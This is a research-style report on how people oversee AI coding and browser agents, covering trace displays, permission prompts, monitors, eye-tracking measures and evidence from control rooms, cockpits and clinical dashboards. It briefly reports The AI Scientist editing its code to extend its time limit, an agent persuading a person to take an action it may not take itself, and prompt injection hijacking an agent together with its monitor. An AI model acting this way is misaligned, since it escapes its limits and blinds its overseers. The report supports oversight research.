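# Where human overseers look, and how AI agents should show their work

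## What an overseer is shown, and how looking is measured

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps largely on its own, using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or browse the web. A human overseer watches the agent, checks its work and corrects its mistakes, and is often the person who set the task. Agents leave long records of their work and people read little of them, so designers disagree about what to show overseers and when to make them stop and read it. Engineers faced much the same problem decades earlier in cockpits and power plants, and many of the terms used in oversight come from there.

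### One session on the screen

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people who knew some Python a task in which a developer asks a coding agent for a function that adds up what a member owes. The function has to treat approved, refunded and cancelled charges differently. The researchers planted a fault in the agent's code so that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

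Before any code changes, the developer can read the plan, a list of the steps the agent intends to take. While the agent works, the developer can watch a live view, such as the terminal as commands run or a browser window in which the agent tries out a page. The reasoning trace, the text in which the agent states its thinking, scrolls next to the live view. Even when an agent shows its reasoning, the user may not see the model's full chain of thought, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions. The action log separately records each tool call, such as running a command or opening a file, with its arguments and result. The reasoning trace and action log, as the overseer sees them, together make up the trace.

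Some actions trigger a permission prompt, which halts the agent until a person allows or refuses that one action. When the agent finishes, the developer gets a summary and the changed files, usually as a diff that marks the lines the agent added and removed.

Products arrange these pieces differently. Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the manual for its Claude coding app, describes three levels of detail for the transcript. Verbose shows every tool call, file read and intermediate step; Normal condenses tool calls into summaries; Summary shows only the final responses and the changes. OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes a sidebar with the plan, sources, generated files and a task summary. The app also sends a notification if a task ends or needs approval while the app is in the background. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a Microsoft Research study by Grunde-McLaughlin,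 Mozannar and colleagues (2026), examines Magentic-UI, a browser agent that shows its text trace beside a live browser. An icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot.

Settings also determine how often the developer has to respond to a prompt. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but stops for approval before most edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the developer. The classifier is a second model that separates actions that may proceed from those that may not. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto as the default for terminal sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so subscribers who keep the default see far fewer prompts than those who choose Manual.

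But much of what the developer can read is the agent's own account of its work. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an air traffic controller who doubts an AI system's alert can compare it with flight strips or alerts from ground staff. A developer who doubts the agent's final summary has to check the files or run the code.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call it supervisory control when a machine does a task while a person watches and steps in. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) derive the name from the way a manager gives staff general directives and gets back summaries. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. In elaborate cases, such as a power plant, the supervisor repeats five steps: planning,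 instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better next time. Monitoring involves small, quick adjustments, while the lessons feed back into planning much more slowly.

The cycle fits coding agents fairly well. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers used settings to control the agent before typing a prompt, then planned with it, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed its output afterwards. Counting how often people look at a running agent therefore measures only part of their oversight.

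Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything in the system at once. Their ideal display would provide all the information appropriate to a particular decision "but no more", and would alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention. Such a display is hard to build because the designer has to know in advance which decision the supervisor will face. The difficulty grows with the number of agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight of many continuously running agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, which means deciding which agents deserve scrutiny and when one should pause for a human.

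### From record to action

A recorded fault leads to a correction only if it is displayed and someone then looks at it, notices it, understands it and acts on it. Versions of this chain have existed for years. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) offers a way to find out why people fail at security tasks that software leaves to them. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023), written for aviation, describes a chain from fixation through awareness, understanding and projection (working out what will happen next) to action.

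The missing refunds show how each link can break. The fault is in the file from the moment the agent saves it, but if the developer reads only the final summary, the faulty lines never appear on the screen. The automatic checks in the experiment passed the bad code, so this is a silent fault, an error that triggers no failed test, alarm or other outward sign.

Suppose the developer does open the diff. She may look only at the lines on cancelled charges. Or she may look at the right lines and not notice that a subtraction is missing, since an absence is easy to overlook. If she tries an example with a fully refunded charge of 50 and gets a balance of 50 instead of zero, she may notice the odd number but blame her own example. Or she may understand what is wrong and let it go, because the release is due in an hour and she assumes a colleague will catch it.

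The losses multiply. Write D for displayed, L for looked at, N for noticed, U for understood and A for acted on. The chance that a recorded fault gets corrected by this route is

P(D) × P(L given D) × P(N given L) × P(U given N) × P(A given U),

where each step assumes that all the earlier ones succeeded. If every link holds nine times in ten, the product is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, and four faults in ten slip through although no single step looks bad. The arithmetic also caps what a designer can gain at any one link. If people open the action log for one fault in ten, then rewriting the log more clearly cannot get more than a tenth of those faults corrected through it, unless the rewrite also makes people open it more often.

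### Measuring where people look

Laboratories study the second link with eye trackers, cameras that estimate where on a screen a person is looking. The basic unit is the fixation. *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal* defines it as a period in which the gaze is stable on one location, so that the image falls on the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. Between fixations the eye makes quick jumps, called saccades. Researchers choose how stable the gaze must be, and for how long, to count as a fixation. *Depressive symptoms and visual attention to others' eyes in healthy individuals*, a study of how people look at faces, required the gaze to stay within a radius of 1 degree for at least 100 milliseconds. At 60 centimetres from a screen, 1 degree is about a centimetre, so a gaze that wanders between two neighbouring lines of code could still count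 as one fixation.

Researchers then divide the screen into areas of interest. In a cockpit, an area might be a whole display or one instrument within it; on the developer's screen, it might be the plan, the action log or the diff. Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends in an area, and percent dwell time is dwell time as a percentage of the total time. Larger areas tend to get more dwell time, so *Attention Allocation to Financial Information*, a study of how people read an investor document, also reports dwell time divided by the share of the display that the area covers. Another common measure is the time to first fixation, which indicates how easily people find something.

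Percent dwell time doesn't show when someone looked. If the developer spends 90 seconds of a ten-minute session on the action log, its share is 15%, whether she glances at it throughout or reads it only at the start. In the second case, she misses a file deletion in minute six. Mumaw and Billman describe two measures that would show the difference. Neglect latency is the time between fixations on the same area, and an event-triggered fixation is a look that follows a particular change, such as a failed test. These measures are usually more useful for oversight because they help show whether someone looked after something went wrong.

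For use outside the laboratory, *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at JetBrains Research that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which lines of code a developer viewed and for how long, with the mouse pointer as a fallback. The researchers have not yet tested its line-level accuracy during natural reading, and they warn that the visits it records "estimate exposure, not fixations or understanding".

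Clicks, page opens and time on task are cruder still. A click on the diff pane is evidence only that somebody opened the diff, and a page-open count establishes only that a page reached a screen. Time on task is ambiguous because a developer who is typing nothing may be reading closely or may have left the desk. Dissanayake and colleagues make a related point about activity logs, which can show little activity during hard thinking and a great deal during superficial work.

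### Why a look proves so little

Eye tracking assumes that what a person is looking at indicates what they are currently taking in, which psychologists call the eye–mind hypothesis. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* relies on this hypothesis to compare layouts for AI chatbots. It is a reasonable rule of thumb, but Mumaw and Billman list the ways it fails in a cockpit, and most of them also apply to desk work.

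Pilots sometimes rest their eyes on an instrument while thinking about a holiday, or on a display while attending to the radio. A pilot can also check that the flaps are extended for take-off and, because they expect the setting to be right, fail to see that it is wrong, as happened before the Spanair 5022 accident. Gaze can also miss what people notice, since they pick up movement at the edge of vision without looking directly at it.

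An overseer can be aware of what a display says without understanding what it means. A pilot may read HOLD on the autothrottle display, and be able to repeat it, without knowing that the autothrottle no longer manages airspeed in this mode. In a Boeing 747 simulator study that Mumaw and Billman cite, some pilots looked directly at an unsuitable autopilot mode but didn't change it.

If nobody fixated an indication, probably nobody understood it, unless they saw it in peripheral vision. But a fixation doesn't show that understanding, or any other later step, followed.

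Mumaw and Billman suggest that the correct control action may be the "gold standard" measure, because a pilot who makes the right correction has very probably completed every earlier step. Where several corrections would work, they would look at the outcome, such as whether the aircraft met its altitude and speed limits. They still want the other measures as well, because a correct action can come from habit and a missing one doesn't show which step failed. An evaluator can ask pilots to talk through what they notice, or briefly hide the display and ask for the current airspeed. Asking questions after the flight avoids interrupting the pilot, but the answers depend on memory.

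Dissanayake and colleagues draw the same distinctions for agents. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people say they were. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements or running an extra test. Effective oversight is whether they found the planted fault and fixed it. That last measure is the strongest of the three, but it requires somebody to know where the fault is. In ordinary use nobody does, which is why so much of the firm evidence comes from experiments with planted faults.

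### Hits, misses and false alarms

Scoring overseers by how often they act correctly can be misleading, because an overseer who approves everything unread will be right whenever the agent has done nothing wrong. Psychologists avoid this by counting faulty and sound cases separately. Stopping a faulty action is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Stopping a sound action is a false alarm. The base rate is the share of all actions that are faulty. The numbers below are invented.

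| | Action is faulty | Action is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer stops it | 12 hits | 49 false alarms | 61 |
| Overseer lets it pass | 8 misses | 931 correct passes | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

In this example, 20 of the 1,000 actions are faulty, a base rate of 2%. The overseer catches 12 of the 20 faults, a hit rate of 60%, and wrongly stops 49 of the 980 sound actions, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Her overall accuracy is 94.3%. Approving all 1,000 actions would give a higher accuracy, 98%, without catching any faults.

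The table also shows what the job feels like from the inside. Of the 61 times she stops the agent, she is right 12 times, about one in five. With b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the share of stops that turn out to be justified is

bH ÷ (bH + (1 − b)F).

If the base rate rises to 20% and her skill stays the same, three in four of her stops are justified. A better agent has a lower base rate, so it makes a careful overseer look fussier to her colleagues and perhaps to herself. The base rate is also needed to judge automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a person who checks one action in fifty is negligent or sensible.

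Experiments on agents seldom have a base rate of faults near 2%, because a researcher with an hour per participant needs enough faults to measure how often people catch them. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising a trace, two of the three answers shown with each design were wrong. They reported accuracy separately for wrong and right answers, which separates hits from false alarms. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant six tasks, and the agent's first attempt was faulty in four of them. Hit rates from studies like these are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because people who keep encountering faults have a reason to keep looking.

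## Six views on how agent activity should be shown

Researchers, AI companies and regulators broadly agree that somebody should be able to catch an agent's mistakes, but they disagree about how to get that person's attention. Six views are common. Most people hold more than one, and products such as Claude Code combine several. Designers still have to decide what to favour because overseers have limited time, and each view rests on a different assumption about how they will spend it.

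### Show everything, and keep it

The best argument for recording and showing all of an agent's work is that nobody knows which detail will matter later. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a company that tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens résumés, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and later analyses their performance. If it is biased, each decision may look defensible on its own, and the pattern may appear only when someone compares the use of such agents across many companies. An investigator then needs records that somebody decided to keep long before anyone suspected a problem.

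Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, where, why and how. They assess three ways to get it: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. A log might cover tool calls, internal reasoning, the agent's criticism of its own work and its use of memory. Some logs would have to be kept after the agent stops running, because a user can start a second agent with the same memory and continue the first one's work.

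They would make logs more detailed as the risk rises, rather than log as much as possible everywhere, because an agent that books, buys and writes on someone's behalf leaves a record of that person's life. They expect the logs to be used mostly by regulators, investigators and service providers, after something has happened.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) argues that the more users know about an agent's actions and reasoning, the more easily they will notice that something has gone wrong. It suggests showing users everything that passes between the agent and its tools, partly so that they can spot an outsider trying to manipulate the agent. It also suggests giving users a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger can cover far more actions than approvals can, because it doesn't slow the agent down. But users read it afterwards, so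 the actions in it should be easy to reverse. The paper acknowledges that a reasoning trace can run to thousands of words per action, and that a model's stated reasoning may not be what it relied on.

EU law requires the activity of high-risk AI systems to be logged, but does not require it to be shown. *Article 12* of the AI Act requires providers to build in automatic logging that lasts for the system's lifetime. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

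Article 14 covers oversight. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Neither article specifies how much of an agent's activity should be shown on screen.

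These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law firm White & Case gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The hiring agent would fall under them from December 2027, but a coding agent that fixes a billing function probably would not be covered.

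### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Early in 2026 Anthropic changed what Claude Code shows by default. The terminal had listed the path of each file the agent read, but now it showed a count, such as "Read 3 files". On 11 February WXLCKNO posted *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, and hundreds of comments followed.

In the thread, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the change. He wrote that when the product launched, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. Now it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained of too much output. Anthropic had tried the condensed view on its own staff for more than a month, and Cherny reported that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. He also accepted that the team had "missed the mark" for some users. Anthropic changed the verbose setting to restore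 the file paths without showing the agent's thinking.

Many of the developers who replied to Cherny had been using those file names. A chief technology officer said that in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of the business, so the time to catch the agent going wrong is when it chooses which files to use. The officer wanted to see the names for the first three seconds and then move on to another task. Another commenter, who uses a screen reader, was worse off, because they couldn't glance at text read aloud line by line and had to choose between a useless count and far too much speech.

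The thread shows what some experienced users look at, though people who complain on a forum are a poor sample, and it can't show how many users had ever read the file names. Very few of the commenters asked to see everything, and several rejected verbose mode as too much. They wanted one particular item, early in the run, without having to look for it. One commenter would have been happy to hide all the code and keep only summaries, plans, decisions and questions.

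Another developer in the thread missed seeing the agent's thinking, because the agent would often write that it needed to look something up and then not do it, which was a good moment to interrupt. In a later comment, Cherny described a further change that hides the thinking and also leaves it out of the transcripts stored on the user's machine, with a setting that brings back summaries. These are separate decisions, and only the second stops an investigator from reading the thinking afterwards.

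The two halves of "show and keep" also depend on people in very different ways. A full display is useful only if someone checks it unprompted and spots the one wrong line, while a stored log can still be useful after a year unread if someone opens it once the harm is discovered.

### Show less, arranged around the result

Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report that the raw log ran to 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. They want transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning the few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act on it.

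Their example comes from a computational biology lab where they did fieldwork. An agent had to work out from video whether a fruit fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, checked a plot of the left and right front legs, where he could spot a problem in seconds without reading any code. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something went wrong before the agent classified anything.

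But a selective display like this plot can miss failures that its designer didn't anticipate. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can easily shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the plot looks right, even though every label is on the wrong frame.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a more general version for Magentic-UI, Microsoft's browser agent. They argue that a list of steps detailed enough to reveal a mistake is too long to read, while a summary can omit it. So they put two short lists under the answer. One lists requirements, which are conditions that a correct answer has to meet. A designer can often write these before the agent starts. For example, if the user wants a train on Friday, the search must be set to Friday. The other lists assumptions, which are choices the agent made along the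 way that nobody could easily have specified. For example, an agent working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State, because residents pay a different price.

A symbol beside each requirement shows whether the agent met it, contradicted it or couldn't find out. Clicking the symbol opens the relevant line of the trace and the matching screenshot.

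This design makes better use of the overseer's attention than a scrolling log does, but it depends on her reading the short version properly and opening the long one when something looks odd. It also depends on who fills in the lists. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the entries by hand in the version they tested and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so the overseer saw a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

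### Stop and ask before consequential actions

An agent that needs permission waits until someone answers the prompt, whereas an agent that only keeps a log carries on even if nobody reads it. This is the main attraction of prompts, especially for actions that can't be undone, such as OpenAI's example of an agent starting a large payment. Even a small chance of error may be too much to delegate such a payment, and requiring a person to authorise it first is a standard way to prevent the worst failures.

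If a user asks Magentic-UI to buy museum tickets, it can search, compare and fill in the form by itself, but it needs explicit approval before it pays. Claude Code's Manual mode asks for approval much more often, so its users see a stream of prompts about mostly routine actions, while Magentic-UI's users see an occasional prompt about something serious. OpenAI's argument about payments supports Magentic-UI's approach.

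Shavit and colleagues warn that a person who has to approve many decisions must make each one quickly, and they ask whether a minimum review time would stop people from approving actions without properly reviewing them. They also ask how the person will know enough about an action to judge it. For example, someone who has been answering email for twenty minutes may not know why the agent now wants to delete a folder.

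An agent could also get around a prompt, for example by emailing a person and persuading them to take an action that it may not take itself. Shavit and colleagues would therefore restrict the agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels. They also suggest that agents should stop at intervals, whatever they are doing, until a person renews their permission.

A more basic limit is that the type of action triggers the prompt, whether or not the action is a mistake. If the developer in the refunds experiment had been using Manual mode, she would have had to approve the edit that left out the refunds, but she would have had to approve a correct edit too, and the two prompts would have differed only in the code itself. Prompts are therefore better protection against an unauthorised payment than against a wrong sum, where they help only if the person answering also checks the edit.

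### Put the evidence where people already work

A developer reads a plan because she wants to change it, and she reads a diff because her team won't accept code that nobody has reviewed. A doctor reads an order form because she has to sign it. On this view, designers should put the evidence into documents like these instead of trying to attract people to a new display. If an agent drafted a prescription, the form could show the dose beside the kidney test the agent relied on.

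Claude Code has a plan mode built on this idea. According to Anthropic, the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and in most sessions it can't edit the source until the user approves the plan. The user can also rewrite the plan in an ordinary text editor. Another mode lets the agent edit files in the working directory without asking, and the user reviews the changes afterwards in an editor or with git, the version-control tool many developers already use. Magentic-UI also lets users edit the plan, for example to make the agent prefer a museum's own website to a reseller's.

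Correcting a plan is easy because the agent hasn't done anything yet, but it requires the user to foresee what could go wrong. Passi and Singh call this kind of work steering, and the biology laboratory argued at length about how much of it to do. With a sparse prompt, the agent had to supply the method itself, which exposed its mistaken assumptions. A full prompt gave it intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a full prompt would "smuggle a solution" into a task meant to test the agent. In one small trial, the agent did a little worse with the sparse prompt, while the full prompt cost more to run. Outside a benchmark, there is no problem with giving the agent the solution, but a user who has to write it out may see little reason to use the agent.

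Placing evidence in existing work relies on the habit of reading diffs, which developers learned when colleagues wrote the code at a colleague's pace. This view depends on developers reading just as carefully when an agent has written ten times as much. It also depends on the plan being a good guide to what the agent then does. Even if the plan for the billing function had been flawless, the refunds could still have gone missing in the file.

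### Let software watch, and call people for exceptions

Chan and colleagues expect software to do most real-time monitoring, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to follow. A person watching one agent also could not see some harms. For example, several trading agents might together keep prices high while each behaves reasonably on its own. Software that pools data from all of them can raise an alarm when their prices start to move together. The company running the agents can then pause the activity until it confirms that the user approved it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

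They think this suits clear rules best, such as limits on tools, caps on usage and bans on sharing sensitive information, because the software has to decide immediately. It doesn't require anyone to store a log, which matters to businesses that don't want an AI company holding their data.

Shavit and colleagues propose a more ambitious monitor, a second AI model that reads the first one's reasoning and actions and compares them with what the user wanted. They warn that running the same model twice might double the cost, while a smaller monitor would be cheaper but might miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent. They also warn that a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could hijack the agent and then the monitor when it reads the same text, so nobody would be alerted.

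The idea is already in wide use. From version 2.1.283 onwards, Claude Code's auto mode, with its classifier, is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use a special configuration for health data. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

This approach lets a busy overseer do other work until the software alerts her. But she can't choose when the alert comes, and she then has to judge a case that was hard for the software to judge, without having followed the work. She also has to trust the software about everything it let through. A monitor that looks only for forbidden actions, for example, wouldn't alert her to a billing function that ignores refunds, because the function breaks no rule about tools or data.

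### Give overseers time, skill and authority

Passi and Singh think the usual approach to oversight is mistaken because it relies on users for safety and gives them a pause button or an approval prompt without first establishing whether they can do the job.

They argue that supervising agents is harder than supervising older machines because the user sets only the goal and the agent decides how to pursue it. Things can go wrong when the agent turns the goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into action. During tests of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

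Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires four things: adequate knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button doesn't help overseers who can't tell when to press it. Yet in the products they studied, most of the effort goes into intervention and the least into knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did. Overseers in this position risk becoming "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures that others shaped.

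The biology laboratory shows that overseers can catch an agent's mistakes under the right conditions. One task was to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the error only because its members reviewed how the agent had reached the answer and knew how such an analysis should be done. A list of requirements under the result would have helped only if somebody had thought to include "average each fly first".

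But this team's job is to study agents, so its members had time to reconstruct a run after it ended. Very few workplaces pay anyone to do that. Passi and Singh therefore divide the responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should let users click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it, explain what the controls do, and adjust the detail to the person and the task. An expert on a high-stakes job may need the full tool traces, while a novice may need alerts and a simple summary.

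Organisations that deploy agents should insist on access to logs and a right to independent review before they adopt a system. They should decide in advance what counts as an incident, including cases where the method was wrong but nothing broke. They should name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand that it run again. They should also make oversight part of someone's job, with hours set aside for it.

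Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that overseeing agents wears people out, and that the more people rely on agents, the less they practise the judgement oversight requires. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise their own fatigue, rotating them and taking deliberate steps to preserve their skills. Passi is an author of both works, so the two are not independent.

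Mitchell and colleagues cite Ben Green, a critic of policies that require human oversight, for the point that the presence of an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. They also cite him when they object that governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision. Article 14 is open to that objection. It requires a system that people can effectively oversee, but a provider could supply every tool the article lists to an overseer who has four minutes per case. Even if she had an hour, the organisation would still be relying on her to find the faults, and to keep looking for them after months with hardly any.

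### Where the views part on the facts

Much of this disagreement is about how people behave, so evidence can settle some of it. Showing everything and showing less both fail if people don't look at a display that doesn't interrupt their other work. It would then matter whether not looking is a mistake. If faults are rare and reading is slow, an overseer who seldom opens the log may be using her time well, and a designer should care more about when she looks than how often.

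The case for prompts depends on whether interruptions make people check the agent's work or just click through. A better layout would help if people miss things because the screen is badly arranged, and better placement would help if they never go to that screen. Neither will help much if people often look straight at a fault without noticing it.

Giving overseers time and authority helps only if they can keep checking, week after week, while the agent gets nearly everything right. If they can't, software will have to do more of the monitoring. Whether software can do this, and which faults it would leave for people to find, may matter more than any feature of the display.

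## Do people look at displays that do not demand attention?

Passive displays, such as gauges, dashboards, action logs and scrolling reasoning traces, show information without stopping anyone's work. People do look at them, but how much seems to depend on whether watching is their job. Operators and pilots look at them constantly, while doctors and developers often don't.

### Control rooms

At one Canadian nuclear plant, four reactors share an open control room. Each reactor has its own operator, who can also see the panels and alarms of the other three. During normal operation, their work might seem to be a vigilance task, in which someone waits for a rare, faint signal while nothing else happens.

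Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) studied operators at two plants for *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*. They found that monitoring was hard because readings kept changing in ways that meant nothing, and the operators had to work out which changes were worth pursuing.

The operators coped partly by altering the interface. They made important information stand out, reduced meaningless changes, created new information and shifted some of their mental work to the equipment. For example, an operator waiting for a tank to fill could move an alarm's threshold so that it sounded just before the tank was full, and then stop watching the level. Roth calls this "finishing the design" in *Finishing the Interface Design*, a summary of the same fieldwork. Operators adapted their displays at both plants, one with almost entirely hard-wired analogue instruments and the other with slightly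 more computer technology. Roth concludes that monitoring a plant in normal operation is more like solving problems than keeping watch.

*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes a follow-up study at a plant with more automation and computer displays, where researchers observed 11 operators for about 88 hours. The operators kept their workload within what they could handle. They also needed to know more about the interface, which makes sense because they had to open a screen page to see it.

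An agent's trace is similarly noisy, since most of its lines record routine steps. But plant operators know their plant well enough to decide in advance what to watch for, which is harder for a developer whose next run may be quite unlike the last. The closest equivalent to the tank alarm would be a setting that flags any file the agent opens in the payments folder. The chief technology officer who complained about "Read 3 files" might have found such a setting more useful than a choice of more or less text.

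### Cockpits

Eye tracking shows more exactly where professionals look. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, put eye-tracking glasses on 17 Boeing 737 crews in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew four busy but normal arrivals at Heathrow, two by hand and two on autopilot. One pilot flew while the other monitored, and the captain and first officer swapped roles.

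Jarvis analysed 375 seconds of each arrival. Pilots looked most at the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking, and the main navigation display. The table gives the average time each pilot spent looking at them, with the share of the 375 seconds in brackets.

| | Attitude display | Navigation display |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, by hand | 212.8 s (57%) | 18.0 s (5%) |
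| Flying pilot, autopilot on | 47.8 s (13%) | 52.5 s (14%) |
| Monitoring pilot, colleague flying by hand | 58.5 s (16%) | 36.4 s (10%) |
| Monitoring pilot, autopilot on | 39.8 s (11%) | 50.5 s (13%) |

When the autopilot was keeping the aircraft level, the flying pilot spent less than a quarter as long looking at the attitude display as when flying by hand. Some of the freed time went to navigation. The pilots were experienced and knew that a researcher was recording their eye movements, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

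The UK regulator advises pilots to monitor their instruments under autopilot just as they would when flying by hand. Jarvis thinks this may be unrealistic. It may not even be desirable, if a pilot can use the time better elsewhere.

The monitoring pilot is supposed to be a safeguard, but with the autopilot on, both pilots spent similar amounts of time on both displays. Jarvis suggests that two pilots can therefore leave the same gap in monitoring instead of covering for each other. A software team that adds a second reviewer could have the same problem if both reviewers read the same summary and skip the same log.

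Jarvis cites a model in which pilots look more at displays that stand out, take little effort to look at, are likely to show something new, and show information that matters. A cockpit instrument takes little effort to look at because it is always in front of the pilot, but most dashboards take a lot.

### Dashboards behind a link

*Electronic Health Record Feedback to Improve Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Infections* (Linder et al., 2010) reports a randomised trial of a dashboard at 27 primary care practices in Massachusetts. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, which antibiotics rarely help. The dashboard showed clinicians how often they did this compared with their colleagues and national benchmarks, and linked to individual patients' records. It also included billing data so they could see whether they were charging less than their peers. Pilot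 users had found the dashboard useful.

During the nine-month trial, the researchers emailed a reminder every month. Of the 258 clinicians who had access, 186 never opened the dashboard, 47 opened it once, and 25 opened it more than once. The data changed monthly, so seeing every update would have required opening it about nine times. The most frequent user opened it seven times.

Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 47% of visits for respiratory infections, whether or not their practice had the dashboard.

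Within the dashboard group, though, those who had opened the dashboard at least once prescribed antibiotics at 42% of these visits, compared with 50% for those who hadn't. The dashboard may have helped them, or careful prescribers may have been more curious about it. Linder and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no figures for how users and non-users prescribed before the trial. Users were also older, saw more patients and were more likely to be staff physicians.

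Even if the dashboard caused the whole eight-percentage-point difference, the group's average would have fallen by only about two points, because only 28% of clinicians used it. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall of seven points. The trial is therefore good evidence that few people open a dashboard like this, but poor evidence of its effect on those who read it.

The dashboard was in a reports area with about ten others, and clinicians could see patients without opening it. Linder and colleagues add that feedback about a short illness is hard to use, because the clinician has to remember it until the next patient with a cough comes in. They also acknowledge that the launch was weak, with no hands-on training and little promotion beyond the emails.

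A stronger launch might have helped, but probably not much. Garzón-Orjuela, Parveen and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Interactive Dashboards to Optimise Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, reviewed ten studies, seven of which showed a slight reduction in prescribing. They caution that offering a dashboard may not be enough by itself.

A more recent project did more to show people their figures. *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing* (Percival, Dukes and colleagues, 2026) studied seven walk-in clinics in Iowa between 2018 and 2023. From November 2021, a supervisor emailed clinicians a link to their personal dashboard every quarter. The email was the same for everyone and didn't include the recipient's results. But managers also put each clinician's prescribing rate in a monthly report card, and supervisors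 discussed it in performance reviews, so even clinicians who never clicked the link received their rate.

Antibiotic use fell by 8% at first and then rose by about 1% a month. Meanwhile, clinicians used the diagnostic codes that counted towards the measure 24% less often. One physician assistant told the interviewers, "I've only changed how I play the computer game." Some of the drop in the use of those codes may have been more accurate coding, since other clinicians said the feedback had shown them they were using the wrong codes.

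Percival and colleagues couldn't measure who opened the dashboard, so they couldn't separate the effect of reading it from the effect of having a boss who had seen the number. They could count the use of another passive aid the project added, order sets (ready-made lists of treatments) that advised against antibiotics for bronchitis and colds. Clinicians used them fewer than ten times a month, in clinics that handled about 11,000 visits a month.

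The coding result suggests that scoring developers on how often they open the action log is a risky way to get them to read it. They would probably open the log more often, but they might not read much more of it.

### Developers and running agents

The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* behaved more like the clinicians than the pilots. They rarely watched an agent as it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. When they did look, they skimmed. Several relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns.

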